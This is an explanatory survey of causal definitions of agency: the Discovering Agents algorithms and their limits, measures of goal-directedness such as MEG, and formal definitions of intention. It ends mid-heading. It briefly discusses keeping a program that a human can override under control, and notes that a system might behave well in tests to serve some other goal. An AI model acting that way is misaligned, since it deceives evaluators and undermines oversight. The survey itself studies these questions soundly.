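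Algorithm 2 requires no further experiments. It labels the variable at the head of each terminal arrow a decision and the variable at the tail a utility. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through a chain. All other variables are chance variables. The mouse's graph has one terminal arrow, so the result is one agent with one decision (which way to go) and one utility (the cheese). If a system's mechanisms don't respond to one another, the result is an ordinary causal graph with no agents.

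Kenton and colleagues apply this to a program that makes two decisions in a row, either of which a human may override. Terminal arrows run from the program's utility to both of its policies, so the algorithm correctly assigns the two decisions to one agent. An arrow also runs to each policy from the way overriding works. An earlier paper by Langlois and Everitt had drawn the policy as if it were an ordinary decision, with an arrow into it from the override, which suggested that the program could see whether the human was about to step in. The mechanised graph shows that the program can't see this when it acts, but that its policy can still adapt to how the human usually overrides it. This distinction is important for keeping a program under human control.

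A third algorithm converts an influence diagram back into the mechanised graph it implies. It uses a criterion that Koller and Milch published in 2003 to determine whether an arrow runs from a variable's mechanism to the agent's policy. The test adds a hypothetical, unknown cause of the variable. The arrow is present if and only if learning about this cause would tell the agent more about the utilities its decision can affect, given what it observes and what it does.

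For example, Mr Jones looks out of the window before deciding whether to water his lawn, so once he knows that today is dry, he doesn't need to know how often it usually rains. Watering on dry days is the best policy whether it rains on 30% of days or 95%, so no arrow runs from the rain's mechanism to his policy. Without a window, there would be an arrow, because his best policy would depend on how often it rains. With water costing a tenth of what a green lawn is worth, he should water every day if it rains on fewer than 90% of days, and never if it rains on more.

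A researcher who has already drawn a diagram can use the reverse translation to work out which arrows the diagram predicts, then test some of them instead of starting from nothing.

### When is the diagram correct?

Theorem 1 concerns systems that really do contain agents with decisions and utilities. It states that running Algorithm 1 and then Algorithm 2 on such a system gives its true influence diagram, provided that five assumptions hold:

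1. If we link each decision to those of the same agent's utilities that it can affect, every cluster of linked variables is exactly one agent, with at least one decision and one utility. Different agents may not share a utility, and an agent's decision must have a causal path to a utility of its own.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility, even in situations that hardly ever arise. So agents must notice every change and respond to it perfectly.
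3. Agents break ties in a fixed order. If two policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one and never switches for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms that respond to something for the sake of what follows. In terms of the graph, no terminal arrow points to the mechanism of anything else.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. With the mouse, that includes ice that always carries it to the opposite square.

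The proof that the procedure finds every decision relies on these assumptions. It considers a decision and a causal path from it to one of the agent's utilities. By the fifth assumption, the experimenter can make each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that option 1 gives a utility of 1 and option 0 gives 0. An optimal agent picks option 1. If the experimenter then reverses the last link, the agent picks option 0, which shows that its policy responds to the utility's mechanism. If the experimenter instead cuts the decision off from everything it affects, both options are worth the same. The agent breaks ties in a fixed order, so reversing the link doesn't change its choice. Together, these results show that the arrow is terminal.

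The proof that the procedure never misidentifies anything else as a decision relies on the fourth assumption, which nearly states that conclusion. The theorem therefore shows only that experiments can distinguish the optimising agents in a system from everything else in it, provided nothing else behaves like them. It doesn't show that everything that passes the tests deserves to be called an agent.

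Kenton and colleagues consider the first assumption troublesome and the rest more benign. That seems generous to the second, since no real mouse or AI system always chooses optimally. But the procedure will still find a decision under weaker conditions, as long as the model includes the utility or something on the causal path to it, the utility matters enough to shape behaviour, and the experimenter can make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. Under these weaker conditions, the procedure is no longer guaranteed to avoid false positives.

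Another way to relax the second assumption is to leave open what counts as rational. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define an agent relative to a utility function and a chosen standard of rationality, such as picking the best response to everyone else's policy. They point out that anything can count as an agent if the utility function can be chosen freely. A rock, for example, is perfectly rational under a utility function that values all outcomes equally. That description makes no false predictions only because it makes no real predictions. So they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The pipe-blocking rock fails this test, as it failed Kenton and colleagues' test.

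### Two teammates and a generous diner

Kenton and colleagues give two cases in which the first assumption fails and the procedure draws the wrong diagram.

In one case, a robot helps a human whose preferences only the human knows. The human makes two decisions, the robot makes two after watching what the human does, and all four affect a utility they share. Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised graph, but terminal arrows run from the shared utility to all four policies, so Algorithm 2 assigns all four decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that memory might help to separate the human from the robot, but leave the details to future work. When a single agent remembers what it knew and did earlier, its policies for different decisions don't depend on each other circularly, so circular dependence would be a sign of more than one agent.

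Algorithm 2 can treat two agents with opposite goals as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine two agents who both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one of whom wants as many as possible and the other as few. They use the example to argue that utilities shouldn't be separate variables in the graph, because the link between those two utilities would be logical and not causal. But in a model that includes the number of bicycles and leaves out how each agent feels about it, terminal arrows would run from that number to both policies, so the algorithm would merge the two opponents. Merging a human and a robot with exactly the same goal arguably does little harm, because they are a kind of team, but this is harder to say of opponents.

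The other failure occurs when an agent can't affect its own utility by acting. An example is a diner on an expense account who decides how much to tip after the meal. The waiter's service affects both people's utility, but the tip affects only the waiter's, because the diner doesn't pay for it and it comes too late to improve the service. If we hold the waiter's policy fixed, every tip is equally good for the diner, so the diner's policy doesn't respond to anything. The algorithm therefore labels both the tip and the diner's enjoyment of the meal as chance.

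A diner with a reputation for generosity may well get better service, because the diner's policy influences the waiters' policy, which in turn affects the service. Algorithm 1 finds the arrow between the two policies and includes it in the mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 doesn't use it. This omission could matter a good deal, since promises, threats and reputations all work through what others know about someone's policy. Kenton and colleagues ask which agents would learn to exploit this kind of influence, and how to extend Algorithm 2 to cover them.

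### What makes a variable a mechanism?

The procedure needs a list of variables that somebody has already sorted into object-level variables and mechanisms. Ryan Carey, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' Alignment Forum summary of the paper, objected that a physical system doesn't come with such a list. To apply the definition, we would have to know what counts as a policy and what counts as the system's representation of its influence on the world. We would have to decide, for example, whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a wish to save its queen. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the paper did more to clarify how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them.

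Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method depends on this division but said that repeated games provide a natural one. He pointed to an appendix about a player who repeatedly picks an arm of a slot machine and sees the payout. In a graph of two rounds of this game, the player's policy in the second round depends on the arm and the payout in the first. When the first round's arm and payout are left out of the graph, the path from the machine's payout rate, through the first payout, to the second policy becomes a direct arrow. The two rounds are then merged, so that setting the payout rate means setting it in both rounds and observing the policy means observing it in the second. The resulting mechanised graph has one terminal arrow, and Algorithm 2 correctly identifies the arm as a decision and the payout as its utility.

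In this derivation, mechanisms are whatever carries over from one round to the next, and object-level variables are whatever happens afresh in each round. The derivation also addresses part of a critique by Roman Leventov, who argued under Kenton and colleagues' post that the arrows point the wrong way. A mouse learns about ice by slipping on it, so the arrow should run from events to the mouse's idea of how things work. The arrow does run that way in the two-round version, but the merged graph is a summary that leaves out the learning between rounds.

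Leventov's other main point is harder to answer. People can change their policy in the middle of a round in response to a single event, and others who know this will take it into account. The rounds in which an agent acts then can't be cleanly separated from the gaps in which it learns. An object-level variable affects a mechanism, and Algorithm 1 returns an error. That is better than a wrong answer, but the method doesn't cover some of the most capable agents we know of unless the modeller finds a timescale on which acting and learning are separate. Language models that learn from their prompt raise the same difficulty. The modeller could treat a word, a message or a whole conversation as one round, and each choice would change what counts as the policy.

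MacDermott and Everitt, who both co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, later made the objection themselves. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which Everitt also co-wrote, says that the earlier paper left undefined what makes a variable a mechanism. In its example, cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse can tell where it is and goes towards it. If a modeller draws the cheese's location, the mouse's move and whether it gets the cheese as three ordinary variables, the algorithms find no agent. If the modeller draws essentially the same causal model but labels some variables as mechanisms, the algorithms do find one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* treats this as arbitrary, and defines its own measure of goal-directedness on ordinary causal models to avoid it.

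The objection seems right, but only for some systems. Everitt's answer works for systems that face the same kind of situation many times and learn in between, a large class that includes most reinforcement learning during training. For other systems, someone has to decide what the mechanisms are before the experiments begin, and the experiments can't fully check that decision.

### Mechanisms that depend on one another

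Much of causal machine learning starts from the principle that causal mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one doesn't change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others. The standard example is altitude and temperature. Some countries are more mountainous than others, but air gets colder with height in the same way in all of them because the physics is the same. Researchers have used this principle to work out which of two variables causes the other and to train models that keep working when conditions change.

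The mouse violates both parts of the principle. If the cheese moves from right to left, the mouse's policy changes too. And if we see a well-informed mouse choosing right every time, we learn that p and q are either both above one half or both below it. If we also know that the ice usually lets the mouse go where it chose, we can conclude that the cheese is usually on the right without observing it.

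Kenton and colleagues conclude more generally that a mechanism isn't independent in this sense if it is an agent's policy or is relevant to an agent's choice of policy. They expect the principle to fail for much of the data in sociology and for data from reinforcement learning programs during training. They hope Algorithm 1 could find the mechanisms that depend on one another, so that researchers could still apply the principle elsewhere.

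According to Kenton and colleagues, the statistician Philip Dawid had already drawn graphs with mechanism variables in 2002 and acknowledged that there might be links between the mechanisms, but did not pursue the matter. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) calls a graph without such links an "independent mechanised graph", and adds an arrow wherever a mechanism is relevant to a player's best response. On the causal account of agency, a graph in which no mechanism responds to any other contains no agents. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a related result about groups. If none of a group's components has a mechanism that responds to anything, treating the group as a single variable can't turn it into a non-trivial agent, provided the simplified model relates to the detailed one in certain ways.

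The finding also limits what researchers can infer from ordinary influence diagrams. Kenton and colleagues conclude that using such a diagram to analyze incentives is trustworthy only if no mechanism except a policy responds to another mechanism. They based this on a recommender system that relies on a model of its user, where two readings of the same diagram gave opposite answers about what the system was trying to influence.

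### Running the experiments

In reply to a question on the forum, Zachary Kenton estimated that the work the procedure requires grows with the square of the number of variables, as does the number of pairs to test. But to rule out an arrow between two variables, the procedure in the paper has to try every combination of values for all the others. With twenty other variables that can each take two values, that is more than a million combinations for one pair. Kenton and colleagues mention that faster methods exist, but most of them need further assumptions about the system.

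The interventions can also be hard to make. An experimenter must be able to measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms, and the system must be able to detect the changes. In *First-principles definitions of agents*, a lecture comparing several such definitions, Baltieri (2023) credits the method with showing what a system must include to count as an agent. He lists as limitations the need to choose the variables in advance and the difficulty of intervening in the real world. MacDermott and colleagues also describe the algorithm as theoretical rather than practical.

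Everitt thinks this matters less than it seems. He wrote under the forum post that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that it is almost irrelevant whether practical algorithms exist. When a commenter pointed out that the paper repeatedly speaks of experiments and real systems, he replied that he had put this slightly too strongly. It does matter that experiments could detect agents in principle, because that gives arguments about agents something definite to refer to, even if nobody can run the experiments.

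This defence is fair when people know how a system works. An engineer with access to the training code can often say whether a program would learn a different policy if its actions had different effects, and can correct a diagram without running anything. Simulated environments are also promising, because researchers can change the ice by editing a number in a file. The defence is weaker when somebody else built the system and outsiders can only watch it, because they have little information on which to base a thought experiment.

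A version that worked from observation would be valuable in those cases. Kenton and colleagues leave it to future work and point to a calculus by Correa and Bareinboim, which can sometimes predict from observational data what would happen if a mechanism changed. An observational version would need mechanisms to change on their own, in ways that don't also affect the agent by another route. The recession wouldn't qualify, because it changed a firm's customers and its costs together. Later papers have mostly developed the theory of mechanised graphs, for example by extending it to groups. Nobody seems to have published an observational version or run the two algorithms on a working AI system.

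## How can the degree of goal-directedness be measured?

Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a system either is an agent or isn't. Suppose one mouse reaches the cheese nine times out of ten and another six times out of ten, and both change course when the cheese moves. Both qualify as agents because they respond to what their actions bring about, and the definition doesn't rank one above the other. But a company that trains a series of AI models may want to know whether the newest one pursues goals more consistently than the last, which requires a numerical measure. Two proposals provide one, and both start from Dennett's intentional stance.

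### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, imagine an observer with two ways to describe a system. A device description lists an output for each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. The observer works out how probable each kind of description makes the behaviour, then applies Bayes' rule. Starting from even odds,

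P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Each kind covers many descriptions, so the observer averages over them, ideally giving longer ones less weight. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws explain its path directly, whereas saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves us to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is close to a tie, because "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is better described as an agent. Its device description is a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

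Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As an agent, the triangle could be heading for any of the balloons, with some mistakes. As a device, it could react only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. Their results convert into these odds:

| What the triangle does | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
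| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

A triangle that moved toward one balloon and then switched to another also counted as an agent, but only when the observer allowed for the triangle's goal to change.

The odds that the system has a goal are higher for the long detour to the blue balloon than for the direct trip to the magenta one. The detour was a worse way to pursue a goal, but it lasted longer and was harder to explain as a series of reactions. The odds therefore measure how confident we should be that the system has a goal, which is different from how closely it pursues that goal.

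Kenton and colleagues have two objections to this approach. First, it can't work when a system has very few possible behaviours, because compressing an already tiny description gains nothing. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves once. It can follow only four fixed rules (go to the cheese, avoid it, always go left, always go right). An observer who gives each rule a quarter of the weight in the device description can never favour the agent description by more than four to one, even after the mouse finds the cheese a thousand times. Second, an observer who never widens the pipe may take the pipe-blocking rock for an agent.

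### The most random mouse that does this well

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random choice does, and call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A goal alone isn't enough to predict behaviour, because knowing that a mouse wants cheese doesn't tell us how good it is at getting cheese. If we assumed that the mouse was perfect at it, a single wrong turn would refute the goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore make one prediction for each level of success. Each prediction is the policy with the highest entropy at that level, meaning the one that spreads its choices as evenly as possible while still getting that much cheese.

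Their mouse faces a different problem from the one on the ice. It doesn't slip, it can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right (each equally likely), and it moves once. Suppose it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a decision and a utility to test. Here the decision is which way to move, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
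2. For every average utility that some policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This mouse averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A mouse that always found cheese on the left but only 60% of cheese on the right would also average 0.6, but going to the cheese 80% of the time on both sides is more random. So every prediction has the form "go to the cheese with probability q, whichever side it is on".
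3. Find which of these policies predicts the mouse best. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the mouse did, which is 0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q). It is highest at q = 0.8, where it equals −0.50.
4. Subtract the score of random guessing, which is ln ½ = −0.69. The result is 0.19.

In general, for a system with policy π and a utility U,

MEG(π, U) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( ln m(d | o) − ln(1/n) ) ].

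Here m ranges over the most random policies from step 2, and the sum covers all the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the action taken, o is what the system observed and n is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system does.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
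| 0% | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as how much evidence there is for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. With a score of 0.19 per move, twenty typical moves are about 47 times as likely under the cheese-seeking policy as under coin-tossing. If the mouse always moved toward the cheese, they would be over a million times as likely.

A mouse that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) towards cheese is 0, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict which way the mouse will go. MEG therefore works even for a single choice between two options, which avoids Kenton and colleagues' objection about small sets of behaviours.

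The measure's drawback is that it compares the goal only with chance, not with the best rival explanation. The marble that always rolls to the heavy cheese scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. If a modeller treats the rock's size as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock gets the highest possible score, ln 10 (about 2.3).

### What the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling a utility doesn't change the score. If we multiply every utility by two, or add five to all of them, the same policies are still the most random ones at each level of success. Older methods for inferring goals from behaviour lack this property. With the mouse's utility, their standard formula predicts that the mouse will find the cheese 88% of the time. If we double the utility, so that cheese counts as +2 and a miss as −2, the prediction rises to 98%, and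 the perfect mouse looks more goal-directed although its behaviour hasn't changed.

The invariance also holds for multiplication by a negative number, which turns cheese-seeking into cheese-avoiding, so the bottom row of the table matches the top. The levels of success in step 2 include the bad ones, and a mouse is as unlikely to accidentally miss the cheese every time as it is to accidentally find it every time. MacDermott and colleagues mention giving the score a minus sign whenever the system does worse than random choice, to tell the two apart, but they leave this out for simplicity.

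The score ranges from zero, for a policy that chooses at random, to the sum of ln n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each one. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only best or the only worst policy for the utility. The maximum is 0.69 for one decision with two options, 1.39 for one with four, and 6.9 for ten two-option decisions in a row. A raw score therefore means little unless we know how large the problem was, and it would be a mistake to rank systems from different tasks by it.

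A system also scores zero for anything it can't affect. All policies then achieve the same utility, so the most random of them is plain guessing, and the difference between the two is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such cases are still a problem. They imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so that random movement looks the same as optimal pursuit of the hole. They think that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we formalise the example. But if both moves lead to the same utility, the mouse scores zero for the reason above, which seems right.

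Suppose Mr Jones's sprinkler and the rain both affect his grass only by wetting the soil. The last result is that he must then score at least as high for the wetness of the soil as for the greenness of the grass. The proof gives each level of wetness a utility equal to the average utility of the grass it leads to, so any policy does equally well by either measure of utility. The same result holds whenever knowing the intermediate variable would make the decision irrelevant to predicting the final one.

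The result doesn't apply to the mouse's position. A mouse that follows the cheese goes left half the time and right half the time, so it scores 0 for being on either side, even though position is its only means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues' cutting tests can separate a means from an end in both cases, but they require an experiment. MacDermott and colleagues see a practical benefit in the result. When it applies, a system that is goal-directed towards an outcome next week must also be goal-directed towards an outcome tomorrow, so an investigator needn't wait a week to find out.

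### A walk along a cliff

MEG was tested in CliffWorld, a simulated grid four squares by ten. The program starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the rest of the top row is a cliff. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes the program up one square. It gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

MacDermott and colleagues calculated two scores for each policy, one using the true reward and the other using the utility function that best predicted the policy. They found this utility function by training a small neural network to assign a value to each square.

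A measure of goal-directedness should fall as a policy gets worse, and in one experiment it did when a good policy was made to act at random more often. With 10% random actions, the policy scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting utility. At 50%, these scores had fallen to 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1.

In the other experiment, the policies were all optimal but the task got easier, because the goal region grew from one square to four:

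| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The true-reward score roughly halves, although it rises slightly at the last step. A smaller example shows why an easier task lowers the score. A mouse faces four doors, one of which hides cheese. If it always opens that door, it scores ln 4, or 1.39. If a second door also hides cheese, the most random policy that always finds cheese picks either door with equal probability. That policy gives the door the mouse always opens a probability of only one half, so the score drops to 0.69. With cheese behind all four doors, the score is 0. When more policies would do well, a good result is weaker evidence that anything was aiming for it.

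The score for the best-fitting utility function stays high because the optimal policy always goes to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true utility function does.

For a single goal square, the best-fitting utility the search found scores 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8. If the network can represent the true reward, the best fit must score at least as high, so the search must have stopped before finding it. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm guarantees only a lower bound in this case.

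The true-reward score also seems very sensitive to small faults. An optimal policy scores 37.8 for the standard goal, but making 10% of its actions random lowers this to 2.4. This is probably because the predicted policies make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas random actions are as likely to take the agent off the cliff as on a harmless detour. A system that pursued its goal well but occasionally acted at random might therefore score surprisingly low.

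### Some utility fits any behaviour

Searching for the best-fitting utility is risky because, whatever a system does, we can invent a utility that assigns 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to anything else. Dennett's lectern can be described this way, as wanting to stay where it is. Any measure that allows such utilities will give every predictable system the highest score.

Orseau and colleagues address this problem by giving complicated goals less weight. MacDermott and colleagues instead restrict which variables the utility may depend on. In CliffWorld, it could depend on the squares but not on the moves, because if it could depend on the moves, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. An investigator has to choose an outcome that the text might influence,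 such as whether a user buys a product.

A bad choice of variables can also hide a goal. If a system is aiming at something that nobody thought to include, it may score close to zero. A system that follows instructions will look aimless unless the instruction is among the variables, because its goal changes with every request. So although a high score is evidence of a goal, a low score may only mean that the investigator chose the wrong variables.

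Restricting the variables still leaves many goals that fit the system's behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and whether it would go for the cheese if it could eat it only later. In a grid with one piece of cheese, all of these possibilities predict the same moves. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats it as normal for a system to have many different interpretations as an agent. The problem gets worse if we don't know what the system believes about the world. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behaviour then fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may dislike it, or may be wrong about where it is.

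In one CliffWorld case, the higher-scoring goal is the wrong one. The policy for the four-square region was optimal for all four squares, but it scored 18.9 for that goal and 35.4 for a narrower one. If somebody blocked the nearest squares and retrained the program, it would presumably head for the others, which we would expect if its goal were the whole region but not if it were the narrower one.

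### When circumstances change

MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's behavior in the situations the system usually encounters. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that always turns right both score 0.69. If the cheese is instead equally likely to be on either side, the first mouse still scores 0.69 but the second scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues add that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to spend their time in different places.

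They regard this as the main drawback of MEG compared with the definition in *Discovering Agents*, which depends on how a system responds to change. They think MEG is better in that it gives a degree, needs no mechanism variables, and treats the utility as a hypothesis that the investigator adds to the model, whereas Kenton and colleagues' procedure has to find the utility among the variables already there. MEG can also run on a laptop, at least for a small grid.

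They suggest that recalculating MEG after an intervention might remove the drawback, but leave this to future work. The choice of intervention would matter. If somebody carries the mouse and the marble to a random square regardless of how they move, both score zero for cheese, because neither can affect whether it gets any. Suppose instead that each always lands on the side opposite to the one it heads for. A mouse that learns of this changes direction and still gets its cheese, while the marble rolls towards the cheese as before and misses every time. The ordinary score is 0.69 for both, but the signed version gives +0.69 for the mouse and −0.69 for the marble.

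More data may not help without interventions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this even for a system that always chooses optimally, has a known goal and correctly predicts what its actions do in its usual surroundings. In the paper's example, a medical program chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. The program is then given new patients, who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one value. It could have either of two models of the world, both consistent with everything observed. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Since we can't tell which model the program uses, we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

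They also derive an exact condition for when past behaviour does rule out a choice. Roughly, the condition is easier to satisfy if the new circumstances were already common in the old data. A high MEG score from ordinary conditions is therefore a reasonable guide to slightly unusual ones, but a poor one to those the system has rarely encountered.

### Cheaper measures and fairer ones

The algorithm for calculating MEG for a known utility is simple in principle. It starts with a guess at how reliably the system picks better actions over worse ones, then compares the utility the system achieves with what the behavior predicted from that guess would achieve. It raises the guess if the system does better and lowers it if the system does worse. But every adjustment requires working out the best predictions for the whole environment, and the investigator has to be able to run other policies in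 it, so recordings of the system alone aren't enough. MacDermott and colleagues expect the calculation to become intractable in large environments, and they tested it only on a grid of forty squares.

Other agents make goal-directedness harder to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each of which chooses its move based on what the other will do. An investigator who treated the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings would mispredict a mouse that bluffs. Modelling the bluff takes game theory, and Rajcic and Søgaard note that the work grows exponentially with the number of decisions or strategies.

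In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) score a policy by the probability of getting it by choosing a reward at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. In practice, they train a classifier to tell the two sources apart. If it gives a probability p that the policy came from a reward, the score is p/(1 − p). They tested this on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state, which policies optimized for a reward tended to do less. The method takes much less computation than MEG, but it doesn't search for the policy's goal and so can't identify it. A classifier that relies on such clues could also give a high score to a policy that moves around a lot without pursuing a goal.

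A different complaint is that all these measures confuse wanting with being able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's capabilities towards a given goal. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with the system's capabilities − random performance).

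A score of 1 means the system makes full use of what it can do, 0 means it does no better than chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. A mouse whose nose points to the cheese 80% of the time, and which always follows its nose, scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. A mouse whose nose is always right, and which wanders off one time in five, finds the cheese just as often but scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

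MEG can also distinguish these mice if the modeller knows what they smell. If the modeller assumes that the first mouse observes a faulty scent, following it is the unique best policy and scores 0.69. If the modeller assumes that the mouse observes the cheese itself, both mice score 0.19. So the complaint is fair mainly when nobody knows what a system can perceive or do. Everitt and colleagues estimate a system's abilities by separately testing each skill that a task needs. They found that most of the language models they tried in early 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. But their measure requires a task set by the investigator, so it can't reveal a goal that nobody suspected.

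A system might also behave well in tests because that serves some other goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to examine a system's internals in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They train small classifiers, called probes, to infer from a network's internal activity where on a map it represents itself and its target as being. They then check whether its moves make sense given those positions. This can distinguish a system that is wrong about where it or its target is from one that isn't trying to reach the target.

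Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that systems contain goals that can be detected. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its parameters, but the classifiers did no better than chance. However, the classifiers were given only raw parameters, and many different parameter settings can perform the same task. Arghal and colleagues instead read the activity of a single network while it works on a particular map. The classifiers' failure shows that a goal need not be encoded the same way in every network, which is a reason to fit new probes to each system.

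## When does a system intend an outcome?

A goal can predict a system's behaviour well, but that behaviour will have many results, and the system aims at only some of them. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy his neighbour Alice's car. Most people would say that he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. A causal account of agency should be able to explain the difference, because the same question arises when a program does harm while doing its job.

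The formal definitions mostly concern the intention with which somebody acts, as when Bob sets fire to his garage with the intention of collecting the insurance. Other senses of the word include intending to do something next week and doing something intentionally rather than by accident. Under the formal definitions, whether an agent intends an outcome depends on what the agent would have done if the outcome had been going to happen anyway. Bob would not have lit the fire if the insurer had been going to pay regardless, but he would still have lit it if Alice's car had been going to be destroyed regardless, so he intended the payout and not the loss of the car.

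### The bomb under the table

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) formalized this idea in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Their agent has a causal model of its situation and a utility for each possible outcome, and it chooses the available action with the highest expected utility. To test whether the agent intended to affect a variable, we imagine that it had acted differently, but hold the variable at the value its actual action would have given it. If the alternative action is now at least as good for the agent, the agent intended to affect the variable.

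In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. To Louis, Rufus's death is worth 100 and going to jail is worth −200. If the bomb is sure to work and the police have a 10% chance of catching him (an invented figure), planting it is worth 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would stay at home, which would be worth 100, so he intends to affect whether Rufus lives. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, staying at home would be worth 0 and he would still plant the bomb, so he doesn't intend to affect whether she lives.

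Suppose he instead values each death at 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. If only one death is guaranteed, staying at home is worth 50, so he would still plant the bomb, and the simple test implies that he intends to kill nobody. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow a variable to pass the test as part of a larger set. If both deaths are guaranteed, staying at home is worth 100, so he would stay at home, which means that he intends to affect both.

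The definition also requires the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would have been enough. Without this condition, Sibella's death would count as intended even when Louis cares only about Rufus's death, because guaranteeing both deaths would still keep Louis at home.

This settles which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values it intends them to take. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, she didn't intend the death. So Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, thinks that value possible, and expects no other possible value to be better.

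The answers depend on the modeller's choices, including what to compare the action with. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics or one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and running either programme costs 1, so the programmes are worth 8 and 6. He picks the first. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends to support both schools and clinics, because doing nothing is at least as good as the first programme only when both are guaranteed (5 + 4 = 9). If we also compare it with the other programme, he intends to support only the schools, because with five schools guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with a natural default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes with whatever society regards as the moral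 choice.

The choice of variables also affects which outcomes count as intended. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the bystander intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the bystander intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is right for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

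### Bob's sums

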